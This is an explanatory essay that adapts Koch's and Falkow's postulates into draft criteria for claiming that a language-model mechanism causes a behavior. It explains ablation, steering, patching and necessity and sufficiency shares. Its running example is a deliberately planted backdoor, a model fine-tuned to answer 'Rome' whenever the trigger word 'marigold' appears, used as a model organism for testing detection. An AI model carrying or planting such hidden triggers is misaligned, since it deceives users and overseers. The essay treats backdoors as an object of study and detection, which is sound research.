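# Koch-style postulates as criteria for claims that a model mechanism causes a behavior

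## Koch's postulates and the parts of a language model

Koch's postulates are a set of conditions for showing that a particular microbe causes a particular disease. They are named after Robert Koch (1843–1910), the German physician who traced anthrax, tuberculosis and cholera to bacteria. Most textbooks list four. First, the microbe must be present in every case of the disease and absent from healthy organisms. Second, an investigator must isolate it from a diseased organism and grow it in pure culture, with no other kind of microbe present. Third, the cultured microbe must produce the disease in a healthy host. Fourth, the investigator must recover the same microbe from that host.

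Interpretability research, which studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs, has a similar problem. Researchers claim that some part of a language model, the *mechanism*, produces a measurable pattern in the model's outputs, the *behavior*, but often their first evidence is only that the two occur together. Microbiologists have worked for nearly 150 years on what further evidence a causal claim needs, first for microbes and then for single genes, and many of their tests have counterparts in experiments on networks. However, interpretability appears to have no published standard under Koch's name, so this mapping is a construction rather than settled practice.

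### Who wrote the postulates

Crediting the postulates to Koch is partly a mistake. *The making of a controversy* (Pohl, 2026), a history of the rivalry over the leprosy bacterium, traces their development. Jakob Henle, an anatomist who later taught Koch, wrote in 1840 that anyone who blamed a disease on microorganisms would have to isolate them and study their properties. In 1877, Edwin Klebs reduced the procedure to three steps: isolate, cultivate and inoculate. Koch's collaborator Friedrich Loeffler supplied the wording in 1883, and Koch repeated the rules in his long 1884 paper on tuberculosis.

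Gradmann (2008), in *Common sense, proper training and sound reasoning*, dates Loeffler's text to 1884 and claims that Koch himself never phrased any such postulates. He says Loeffler wrote down the method the group had used on tuberculosis, as a model for others, and gave it the name. Pearce, a retired neurologist who writes on medical history, gives the older account, in which Koch formulated the postulates during his tuberculosis work of 1882 and presented them to the Tenth International Congress of Medicine in Berlin in 1890.

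Separating the practice from the list resolves much of this disagreement. Koch's group was already isolating, cultivating and inoculating in 1882, and Loeffler turned the practice into a list. But Gradmann's claim is hard to reconcile with Koch's 1890 address. In the passage Pearce quotes, Koch mentions diseases that fail "the third part of the rules". Koch plainly had rules in mind but didn't require every disease to satisfy all of them.

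The versions also differ in content. Loeffler's has three conditions. *Importance of Molecular Data to Identify Fungal Plant Pathogens*, a guide for plant pathologists, gives a three-part version dated 1890. Unlike Loeffler's, it requires that the microbe not occur by chance and harmlessly in other diseases. Neither version includes the recovery step, which later writers added and which is now the fourth postulate in most textbooks.

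### What each condition excludes

The microbe must be present in every case of the disease, because a microbe seen in one patient may have nothing to do with the illness. It must also be absent from healthy people and from other diseases, which rules out harmless microbes that live in everybody. However, presence does not show whether the microbe came before the disease, since it might flourish in tissue that the disease has already damaged. In a letter of July 1879, Koch warned Gerhard Armauer Hansen, the Norwegian physician who had found the leprosy bacterium, to rule out such "secondary epiphenomena", meaning organisms that accompany the disease without causing it.

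Fluid from a sick animal contains blood, toxins and other microbes, any of which could be responsible if a healthy animal sickens after being injected with it. Growing the microbe in pure culture for many generations outside the body removes these other possible causes. Inoculating a healthy animal with the cultured microbe then shows that the microbe was introduced before the illness began. Finally, the investigator checks for the same microbe in the inoculated animal, because laboratory animals can catch illnesses from their neighbors. If the microbe is not found, the illness may have come from elsewhere.

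The conditions depend on each other, as Hansen's experiment shows. In November 1879 he pierced the eye of a patient, Kari Nielsdatter Spidsøen, with a needle carrying material from a leprous nodule. She already had one form of leprosy, and he wanted to see whether he could give her the other. Pohl reads this as an attempt at the inoculation step. It failed, Spidsøen's case went to court, and Hansen lost his hospital post. Even a success would have proved little about the bacterium. Hansen had no pure culture, so the nodule material could have carried some other agent, and his host was not healthy.

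### Microbes that broke the rules

Koch himself found the first serious exception to his postulates when he detected the cholera bacterium in healthy people. He later found healthy carriers of typhoid too, and he dropped the requirement that the microbe be absent from healthy people. The best-known carrier is Mary Mallon, a New York cook quarantined in 1907, who had no symptoms of typhoid but may have infected as many as 57 people. Viral infections can lead to disease even less often. The virology blog post *Koch’s postulates in the 21st century* puts the share of people with poliovirus who develop paralysis at about 1%, so the original requirement would rule out poliovirus as a cause of paralysis, just as it would rule out the typhoid bacterium as the cause of typhoid.

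The pure culture requirement failed for different reasons. Hansen and his rival Albert Neisser both reported growing the leprosy bacterium, and both were wrong. The international leprosy congress of 1897 still accepted the bacterium as the cause of leprosy, though the pathologist Rudolf Virchow pointed out there that the bacteriological proof was missing. Pohl dates its first successful cell culture to 2018. Viruses cannot meet the requirement in its original sense because they multiply only inside living cells. Physicians accepted the hepatitis C virus and the human papillomaviruses as causes of disease long before anyone could grow them in cell culture.

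Some hosts resist infection. Max von Pettenkofer, a Munich hygienist, held that the cholera bacterium could not cause an epidemic without the right local conditions, particularly in the soil. In October 1892, at the age of 73, he drank a culture of the bacterium, developed only mild diarrhea, and took the result as support for his view. He was right that swallowing the bacterium does not guarantee cholera, but wrong to infer that it was not the cause, since a person may have some immunity or a culture may have weakened. Modern versions of the inoculation condition therefore require a healthy and *susceptible* host. Investigators need a way to tell which hosts are susceptible before the experiment. If the only sign of susceptibility is that the host falls ill, no failed inoculation can ever be evidence that a microbe is not the cause.

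A false cause can also pass the postulates, or seem to, which is more worrying than a true cause failing them. Gradmann retells an example that the American virologist Thomas Rivers gave in 1937. For a time, researchers blamed poliomyelitis on streptococci. They regularly found these bacteria in patients, grew them, and produced a kind of paralysis by injecting them into animals, but nobody had asked whether this paralysis was the same disease as human polio. The researchers had followed the steps, but they defined the effect so loosely that they accepted the wrong cause.

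Rivers concluded that applying Koch's rules literally had come to hinder work on viruses, but that researchers should keep to their spirit by showing that a virus causes the disease and does not merely accompany it. Gradmann finds versions of this argument throughout the twentieth century and suggests that people have invoked the postulates mainly to claim descent from Koch's laboratory. He has a point, because an appeal to the spirit of the rules is empty unless the investigator names the experiment that will replace the one that failed, as the better revisions do.

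### A success: *Helicobacter pylori*

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in biopsies of inflamed stomach lining, a condition called gastritis. He and Barry Marshall, a physician, studied 100 endoscopy patients and found the bacteria in almost all of those with ulcers or active gastritis. This met the presence condition for the sick, though some people without ulcers also had the bacteria.

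Isolating the bacterium took luck, because nothing grew in the roughly two days that the laboratory usually incubated its culture plates. Colonies appeared only after some plates stayed in the incubator over the Easter holiday of 1982. Inoculation was harder, because Marshall could not infect piglets. In 1984, after an endoscopy showed that his stomach was normal, he drank a culture grown from a patient. He was ill within about a week. Biopsies on the tenth day showed gastritis, and the laboratory grew the same bacterium from them, which completed the recovery step. Marshall, Armstrong, McGechie and Glancy published the result in 1985 as *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter*, using the bacterium's name at the time.

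The attempt involved one volunteer, whose gastritis had largely gone by the fourteenth day and who never had an ulcer. It showed that the bacterium can cause acute gastritis in a healthy adult. The case that it causes ulcers rested much more on later trials, in which ulcers came back far less often in patients whose infection antibiotics had cleared. Colleagues had objected in the early 1980s that many infected people never get ulcers. This is still true, but it stopped being a good objection once physicians could remove the bacterium and observe the effect on the disease. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

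### From microbes to genes

By the 1980s biologists could remove single genes from a bacterium, and the causal question moved down a level. A bacterium that causes disease has thousands of genes, and most of them do ordinary work such as building the cell wall. Falkow (1988), in *Molecular Koch's postulates applied to microbial pathogenicity*, argued that a gene needs its own test before anyone says that it contributes to disease. His version has three parts:

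1. The trait under study goes with the disease-causing strains or species.
2. Inactivating the suspected gene measurably reduces virulence, the capacity to cause disease.
3. Restoring the gene restores virulence.

Geneticists call the restoring step *complementation*. In *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023) explain what this step adds to the knockout result. The procedure that knocks out a gene may cause other, unnoticed mutations, and one of those could be what weakened the microbe. Making several independent mutants raises confidence only by making that coincidence less likely. If the investigator puts a working copy of the gene back into the same weakened strain and virulence returns, a hidden mutation can no longer explain the loss, because any such mutation is still present.

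When an organism gains a new property after a gene is added, the addition did cause the change, Casadevall and colleagues write, but the effect may depend on the particular setting into which the gene went. They cite an experiment in which researchers added the gene for an immune signal, IL-4, to a mouse poxvirus, expecting a better immune response. The virus became more lethal, but this does not show that IL-4 makes poxviruses deadly in nature. Tests of loss and gain work best together. Oswald Avery's group had both in the 1940s, when an extract of dead virulent pneumococci made harmless ones virulent, and an enzyme that destroys DNA abolished the effect.

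Even a careful restoration can go wrong. Arras, Chitty and colleagues (2015), in *A Genomic Safe Haven for Mutant Complementation in Cryptococcus neoformans*, studied a fungus that causes a deadly meningitis. Protein-coding genes fill about 85% of its genome, so a gene reinserted at a random place will probably break another one. Reinserting the gene at its original place can disturb neighboring genes, and the resulting strain may be impossible to distinguish from contamination with the normal fungus. Arras and colleagues searched the genome for a stretch with no genes in it and chose one 1,544 base pairs long. Inserting DNA there changed neither the activity of the flanking genes nor the course of infection in mice. They also remark that a surprising number of published studies of this fungus skip the restoration step.

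In *Next-generation microbiology*, Kobras, Fenton and Sheppard (2021) extended Falkow's scheme from disease to any bacterial trait, as a guide to checking the long lists of candidate genes that sequencing studies produce. They call the postulates a gold standard but concede that researchers will not always meet all of them. Some genes are essential, so deleting one kills the cell, and researchers can only reduce its activity. Other traits come from many small variations, or from genes whose effects depend on one another, so removing and restoring a single gene may show very little.

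Fredericks and Relman (1996), in *Sequence-based identification of microbial pathogens*, proposed seven guidelines for microbes that investigators know only from fragments of DNA or RNA. The guidelines replace culture and inoculation with a pattern of evidence. The sequence should appear in most cases of the disease, mainly in the diseased organs, and be rarer or absent in healthy hosts and tissues. Its quantity should fall when the patient recovers and rise again with a relapse. The case for causation is stronger when the sequence appears before the disease or when its quantity tracks severity. The kind of microbe that the sequence implies should fit the illness, microscopy should place the sequence in the damaged tissue, and other laboratories should be able to repeat all of these findings. Fredericks and Relman did not require every item in every case. Their guidelines rely mostly on systematic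 correlation, which has known weaknesses. *Detection and Identification of Previously Unrecognized Microbial Pathogens* (1998) notes that an investigator who has only a sequence has no living organism with which to reproduce the disease, and that stray microbial DNA contaminates reagents and collection materials. It adds that generating a sequence from a patient's sample is far easier than working out what the sequence means for the illness.

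### Weights, activations and features

We can ask the same questions about a language model once we have named its parts. A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Suppose a small model gives the highest probability to "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and to "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in the city of". The behavior is completing such sentences with the right city, and we want to know what inside the model produces it.

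A model's *weights* are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Large models have many billions of them. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Editing the weights changes the model for every later prompt, whereas editing activations changes only a single run.

Most current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token's position the model holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to it. This running total is the *residual stream*. Write x for the vector at one position. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things in turn:

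x ← x + (output of the attention heads)

x ← x + (output of the feed-forward block)

An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. In the example, some head might carry information about the Eiffel Tower from the position of "Tower" to the position of "of", where the model has to produce the city. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Because all these parts add their outputs to one running total, an experimenter can remove or replace one part's contribution without changing the rest of the sum in that layer, though later layers will then compute on a different total.

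A vector of, say, 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a vector v of length one, and the dot product v·x measures how far the activations x extend along it. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this is about a place in France", though researchers have no agreed definition of the term. A common working assumption is that many features correspond to directions, so that v·x is large when the property is present and near zero otherwise.

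Researchers often look for such directions with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, simpler network that they train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a long list of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions, and the f's measure how strongly each direction is active. Training penalizes both the gap between x and its reconstruction and having many non-zero f's at once. There are usually many more learned directions than dimensions in x. Researchers then look at which texts make a given f large and label the direction accordingly. The label is a hypothesis about what the direction represents, initially based on a correlation between those texts and f.

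A *circuit* is a set of parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a task. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, the circuit might be a few early feed-forward blocks that add "Paris" information at the landmark's position, the head that moves that information to the last position, and a late block that raises the probability of the right token.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it can alter every weight. Training a *low-rank adapter* is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. The experimenter freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the model runs with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A eight rows) holds 65,536. Because the adapter is separate from the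 original weights, an experimenter can remove it to recover the original model exactly, or add it to another copy of the same model.

### Ways of intervening

*Ablation* removes a part's contribution. The experimenter may set it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. The choice can change the result, because zero may be a value that the rest of the model never receives in normal use. To ablate a direction, given by a unit vector v, the experimenter subtracts the component of the activations x along v, which leaves x − (v·x)v. For example, suppose a residual stream has two numbers, x = (3, 1), and the direction for "Paris" is v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·x = 2.6, and ablation leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along v. If the model stops answering "Paris", the direction was needed for the answer on that prompt and with that method of removal.

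*Steering* adds a direction v to the activations, changing x to x + αv, where the experimenter picks the strength α. With α = 2, the same vector becomes (4.2, 2.6), and its extent along v rises from 2.6 to 4.6. If the experimenter steers with this direction while the model reads the Colosseum sentence, and it now answers "Paris", then adding the direction was enough to produce the answer there. A large α can push the activations so far from their usual range that the output turns to nonsense.

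*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and stores the output of one attention head at the final position, then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence and replaces that head's output with the stored values. If this raises the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 70%, the head's output carries information that can decide the city. If the probability barely moves, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may also be carrying information about the Colosseum and outweighing the patched head. One advantage of patching over steering is that the copied values occurred in a real run, though in a different context.

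How much these interventions reveal depends on how well the experimenter knows what they should find, and in an ordinary model nobody knows this in advance. One remedy is to use a *model organism*. Biologists use the term for species, such as the mouse or fruit fly, that they study in place of humans. In AI research it means a model that researchers deliberately train to have a property they want to study. That property is often a *backdoor*, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A researcher could fine-tune the small model to answer "Rome" to every question about a landmark whenever the prompt contains the word "marigold", and to answer correctly otherwise. The researcher knows the trigger and the planted response, and can test whether colleagues who know neither can find them with their own methods. But even the researcher still has to discover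 where in the weights training put the backdoor.

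## What stands for the microbe, the host and the disease

Most things in Koch's laboratory have a counterpart in the example of the small model that answers "Rome" whenever its input contains "marigold". The model's wrong answers correspond to the disease, and the same model before fine-tuning, which answers correctly, corresponds to the healthy host. Whatever fine-tuning changed inside the model to produce the wrong answers corresponds to the microbe. The table extends the comparison to the procedures and shows where each match is loose.

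| In microbiology | In a language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | *Behavior*: a measurable pattern in the outputs on stated inputs | The experimenter chooses the inputs and the measure |
| Healthy host | *Naive model*: a comparable model without the behavior | It may already contain the mechanism |
| Microbe or gene | *Mechanism*: the part of the weights or activations that supposedly produces the behavior | It has no natural boundary |
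| Pure culture | *Isolation*: picking out the mechanism so that an experimenter can change it separately | Nothing grows, so nothing dilutes the contaminants away |
| Inoculation | Planting the mechanism or behavior in the naive model | The experimenter sets the dose, and it stays there |
| Knocking out a gene | *Ablation* | The experimenter must choose what to put in the gap |
| Complementation | Restoring the removed part to the same model | Putting back the same numbers always works |
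| Finding the microbe again | *Recovery* of the planted item | It is trivial for anyone who knows where to look |

*Inoculation* here has nothing to do with "inoculation prompting", which is a training technique.

### Koch's version or Falkow's

Koch's postulates are about an agent that enters a host from outside. Falkow's version, which is about a part of an organism that an experimenter removes and restores, fits most claims about language models better. Training builds a mechanism out of weights that the model already has, so the mechanism is part of the model, and the usual experiment removes something from a model that shows the behavior.

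Low-rank adapters are a partial exception, because an experimenter can load one into a clean copy of the model, much as Koch injected a culture. But an adapter is more like fluid from a sick animal than a pure culture, since the fine-tuning that planted the behavior may also have changed the model's tone or answer length.

Falkow's restoring step tells us much less in a network than in a bacterium. It guards against hidden mutations, but someone who ablates an attention head knows exactly which numbers changed. Putting them back recreates the original model, so the behavior is certain to return. Restoration is more informative when the experimenter puts back less than they removed. Suppose they ablate a head's whole output and then restore only its component along one direction. If the behavior returns, the rest of that output was not needed, and general damage from the ablation can't explain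 the loss. Restoration also serves its original purpose when the removal involved further training, which can change many weights at once.

Falkow's scheme also doesn't test what the gene does in a harmless strain. We would like to know the equivalent for a mechanism, because a part can be essential to a behavior and still be unable to produce it in a model that doesn't already show it. A workable set of criteria therefore combines Falkow's removal test with Koch's test of introducing the microbe into a healthy host.

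### Where the comparison breaks down

A small dose of a microbe can cause the full disease because the microbe multiplies, but a planted mechanism doesn't grow. If an experimenter steers a naive model with a direction and nothing happens, the dose may have been too small. If the behavior appears only at ten times the greatest strength the direction reaches in normal use, the result is weak evidence about how the original model works. Any claim about planting should state the dose and compare it with the normal range.

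A mechanism has no boundary comparable to a bacterium's cell wall. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an item in a sparse autoencoder's learned list, and a node in a circuit. Two teams could study the same behavior, draw the boundary differently, and both report a successful ablation. The label on a feature can be uncertain too. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, a direction that separates them from the rest could represent honesty or formality. Finding out which requires texts that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest.

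A naive model, meaning one that lacks the behavior, may still contain the mechanism. Of the differences between networks and bacterial infection, this one worries me most when the postulates are applied to networks, although it is the one that worries me least for bacteria.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may only switch on a mechanism that the original training built. Adding the switch to the naive model would then produce the behavior, even though the naive model already contained most of the mechanism. Finding a candidate mechanism in the naive model too is therefore weak evidence against it, just as finding the cholera bacterium in healthy people was weak evidence that it didn't cause cholera.

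### A template for claims

Much of this vagueness goes away if a claim has to fill in a fixed sentence:

*In model M, on inputs D, mechanism C causes behavior B, compared with naive model M0.*

For the marigold model, M is the fine-tuned model and M0 is the same model before fine-tuning. D might be 200 questions about landmarks outside Rome, each containing the word "marigold". B is the percentage of them that the model answers with "Rome", and C might be the output of one attention head. Two numbers then describe how strongly C bears on B. Write M − C for the model with C ablated and M0 + C for the naive model with C added:

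necessity share = [B(M) − B(M − C)] / [B(M) − B(M0)]

sufficiency share = [B(M0 + C) − B(M0)] / [B(M) − B(M0)]

The denominator of both shares is the difference between the affected model, M, and the naive one, M0. Suppose M answers "Rome" 80% of the time and M0 does so 2% of the time, a difference of 78 points. Ablating the head brings M down to 20%, and adding the head's output to M0 brings it up to 41%. Ablation therefore removes 60/78 of the difference, a necessity share of 0.77, and adding the output creates 39/78 of it, a sufficiency share of 0.50.

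Neither the necessity shares nor the sufficiency shares of different components have to add up to 1. Suppose fine-tuning built a part that detects "marigold" and another that promotes "Rome" when the detector fires. Removing either part eliminates the behavior, and adding either one alone to M0 does not produce it, so each has a necessity share of 1 and a sufficiency share of 0. If the model instead has two complete routes from "marigold" to "Rome", each route has a necessity share of 0 and a sufficiency share of 1.

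An ablation can also produce a high necessity share by breaking the model. If the output becomes gibberish, the model never answers "Rome", and the share is 80/78, or 1.03. The experimenter should check that the ablated model still answers ordinary landmark questions correctly.

Many researchers prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), to raw percentages, because a rise from 2% to 10% is a large change in log-odds. On that scale, the same four results give a necessity share of 0.53 and a sufficiency share of 0.67, which reverses their order. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they run the experiment.

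Both shares are unreliable when the difference between M and M0 is small. If M shows the behavior 5% of the time and M0 2%, each tested on a separate sample of 200 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points. Because the difference could be zero, dividing by it gives a meaningless share.

### Six draft criteria

With these terms, the microbiologists' conditions become six criteria for a claim that a mechanism causes a behavior. The criteria are a draft, and no research community has adopted them.

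1. **Association.** C is present or active when M shows B, and absent or inactive when M does not show it and in M0.
2. **Isolation.** The experimenter can change C separately from the rest of the network, without disturbing unrelated behaviors.
3. **Necessity.** B falls when the experimenter removes C from M, on stated inputs and by a stated method of removal.
4. **Sufficiency.** B appears when the experimenter puts C into M0, or into a run that lacked it.
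5. **Recovery.** Investigators find the planted item again without anyone telling them what it was.
6. **Transfer.** C has the same effect in another prompt, fine-tune, training run or model family, and the claim names which.

Association is mainly a reason to investigate further, and a true claim can fail this criterion when M0 already contains C. Recovery applies directly only to things that someone planted. For a behavior that arose in ordinary training, recovery can show only that the search method works on known cases.

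Transfer needs to be a separate criterion for models. When Koch inoculated an animal, he was already moving the microbe into a different individual, often of a different species. A naive model, however, is usually the same network at an earlier stage of training, so success there is little evidence that the result would hold in any other network.

### What biologists mean by "necessary and sufficient"

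Biologists have argued over whether experimenters should use the words "necessary" and "sufficient". In logic, both describe relations without exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, traditionally defined as people born within the sound of the Bow Bells. Birth in that area is necessary because all Cockneys were born there, and sufficient because everyone born there is a Cockney. A single exception to either claim would refute the definition.

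Geneticists call a gene "necessary" for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process, and "sufficient" if adding or overactivating it makes the process occur in excess, or where or when it normally would not. Neuroscientists adopted this usage for groups of neurons, especially with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, call this use of "necessary and sufficient" a misapplication of logic and recommend "indispensable and inducing" instead. They object most to "sufficient". In a passage that Neurocritic (2018) quotes in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, they argue that activating a single neuron may be enough to trigger an effect without being enough to carry it out. They prefer words such as "triggers" or "promotes", but they finally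 advise spelling out the limits of each experiment rather than relying on any short phrase.

Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that the phrase summarizes experiments and was never meant as a definition. A gene can be sufficient but not necessary because another gene does the same job, or necessary but not sufficient because the process needs several genes together. They add that nobody who calls a gene sufficient thinks a piece of DNA in a test tube of water would be enough. They think the proposed replacements just substitute one shorthand for another.

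They do concede that if activating a population of neurons evokes a behavior and silencing the same population stops it, different neurons within it may be responsible for the two results. For such cases they suggest writing "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". Circuits in language models have the same problem, and so does a single attention head, because its output contains many directions. A head's necessity share and sufficiency share may reflect different parts of what it writes to the residual stream.

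Anderson and Sternberg also distinguish *permissive* causes from *instructive* ones. A car needs gasoline to run, but adding more doesn't make it go faster, whereas pressing the accelerator does. Removing either stops the car, so only an experiment that adds something can tell them apart. An early layer that the model needs to read any sentence is permissive, like gasoline. Its necessity share would be near 1 for the marigold behavior and almost every other behavior, but adding it to M0 would do nothing because M0 already has it.

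A part can also be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that animals can retrieve memories without it, yet activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. An experimenter who relied only on the removal studies might never have tried activation.

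Gomez-Marin (2016), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, makes a more radical criticism. He argues that when neuroscientists call a circuit sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse, they mean that it is "sufficient for us to activate circuit X" to see the chase. The rest of the brain, the body and the laboratory setting all contribute, so he calls such conditions only "relatively sufficient" and "contingent necessary". He adds that most of these results are averages over trials and animals, and that being able to intervene on a behavior is different from explaining it.

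Grace Lindsay takes a similar view of sufficiency in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. She argues that many circumstances are sufficient for a behavior only in combination, and that neuroscientists rarely know all of them, partly because they can't observe everything between the neurons they activate and the behavior. This is less of a problem in language models, where researchers can record every activation, though they still have to work out which ones matter.

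Anderson and Sternberg have the stronger argument about logic. Geneticists know what they mean by "sufficient", and readers wouldn't learn which conditions the experimenter held fixed if the word were changed to "inducing". But Gomez-Marin and Lindsay are right that the conditions belong in the claim, which is why the template names the model, the inputs and the comparison. Gomez-Marin is also right about explanation, since we can't tell from a necessity share of 0.77 how the head turns "marigold" into "Rome". Anderson and Sternberg accept this limit, and call such tests a critical first step that shows researchers where to look.

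### Which evidence each claim needs

Joshi and colleagues raise a related problem in interpretability. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three rungs: *association*, *intervention* and *counterfactual*. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Let h be the activations at some layer and y the model's response.

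An associational claim is that a layer's activation h predicts refusal y, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). A researcher can establish this by recording activations, but the recordings do not show that the layer computes refusal or even that later layers use the information. An interventional claim is about p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal when the experimenter sets h to a chosen value h′. If refusals become more common after this intervention, changing the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

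A counterfactual claim concerns one particular case. Suppose a user has tricked the model into complying with a harmful request x₀. The question is whether the model would have refused that request if h had been different. Pearl's procedure is to infer the hidden factors that shaped the actual case, change h, and work out the result with those factors held fixed.

In this scheme, the association criterion belongs on the lowest rung. The two shares belong on the middle rung because each is the effect of a specified intervention, averaged over a specified set of inputs.

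Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching shows sufficiency but not necessity. Patching a set of components S shows that changing S is enough to shift the output on average. Other components might shift it just as well, and the experiment doesn't show what the model would do without S. In the landmark example, patching one head may produce "Paris" in the Colosseum run, but the model may not depend on that head in the Eiffel Tower run, where other heads may carry the same information. For Joshi and colleagues, necessity is the counterfactual claim that the output for a particular input would have been different with S ablated. They treat uniqueness, the claim that no other set of components would have the same effect, as a further requirement.

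Joshi and colleagues are right about this kind of patching, but their argument that interventions cannot establish necessity is weaker for networks than for patients. A physician cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. A language model's output depends on its weights, its prompt and the random numbers used to pick each token, and an experimenter can hold all of these fixed while running the prompt again with S ablated. This answers the counterfactual question for that prompt and method of ablation, but it does not establish which method is right. They list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

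Running each prompt twice, with and without the ablation, also shows whether the ablation started the behavior on some prompts while stopping it on others. The necessity share doesn't show this. Suppose that M answers "Rome" on 80 of 100 prompts before ablation and on 20 after. The ablation may have stopped the behavior on 60 prompts and changed none of the others, or it may have stopped it on all 80 and started it on the 20 that had been normal. The share is the same in both cases, but we would call the ablation a clean removal only in the first.

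Part of the disagreement is again about what "necessary" means. Joshi and colleagues graded published claims with a codebook whose example of a necessity test is showing that no alternative achieves the same behavior. This is close to what logicians mean by the word and much stronger than what geneticists mean. By that codebook, a paper that ablates a component and calls it "necessary" has overstated its evidence by one rung.

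Joshi and colleagues applied the codebook to 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of 53.5% of 185 claims could suggest more than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% if they excuse conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models graded the claims, and people checked a subset. Agreement between the models was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure describes wording and does not show that the findings are wrong. "Ablating this head cut 'Rome' answers from 80% to 20% on these prompts" would pass their test, while "this head is necessary for the backdoor" would fail it, even if both sentences described the same experiment.

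## Isolating a mechanism when features overlap

A microbe in pure culture multiplies until nothing else from the sick animal remains. The parts of a network don't multiply, so the isolation criterion has to define explicitly what counts as a pure part.

I suggest two requirements. The part must be *selective*, meaning that changing it changes the behavior but keeps a stated list of other behaviors within a stated tolerance. It must also be *reproducible*, meaning that repeating the search from a different random start, or with fresh prompts, finds the same part. For example, ablating one attention head stops most of the marigold model's "Rome" answers. If the model still answers 97% of ordinary landmark questions correctly, as it did before the ablation, the head is selective with respect to those questions. If accuracy falls to 60%, the ablation has removed something else as well.

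No list of other behaviors is complete, so researchers can show only that a mechanism is isolated from the behaviors they checked. Microbiologists face the same difficulty, since a bacterial culture that looks pure under a light microscope can contain viruses too small to see.

### Which unit to isolate

Researchers have at least six kinds of unit to choose from.

| Unit | What the experimenter changes | Why it may be impure or hard to pin down |
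|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number in a layer's activations | It may respond to several unrelated properties |
| Attention head | The head's output | The output contains many directions, and one task may use several heads |
| Direction | The activations' component along one vector | Other features may overlap with it |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One item in the learned list | Another training run may learn a different list |
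| Circuit | A set of parts and connections | Many different sets may reproduce the behavior |
| Component of the weights | One term in a sum that makes up the weights | Many different sums give the same weights |

Neurons and heads are perfectly reproducible because the network's architecture fixes their boundaries, but they are often not selective. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the attention layers of a small language model and found pieces with recognizable roles, but a single piece typically spanned several heads. The other units can follow a computation more closely, but researchers have to find them by fitting or searching, and a different search may give a different answer.

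### Why the association test needs a random network

Researchers usually start the search for a candidate mechanism by looking for associations. A common tool is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a film review is positive, from a model's activations. A probe that does better than guessing doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to represent the label.

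In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible findings in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

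A probe can succeed on an untrained network because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Two reviews with different words still produce different activations, so the probe itself can learn that activations resembling those for "terrible" go with negative reviews. Its success then shows only that the words carry information about sentiment.

The remedy is to run the same method on copies of the network with fresh random weights. Let T be the score of the finding, such as the probe's accuracy, and let B be the number of random copies (here a count, not the behavior). The test is

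p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, with 20 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better than the random copies only on the middle layers.

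BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so if even one copy matches or beats BERT by chance, the finding fails the usual 5% threshold. BERT's advantage over the random networks also grew in the later layers. More copies would make the test more sensitive, and they take little compute for a model of this size.

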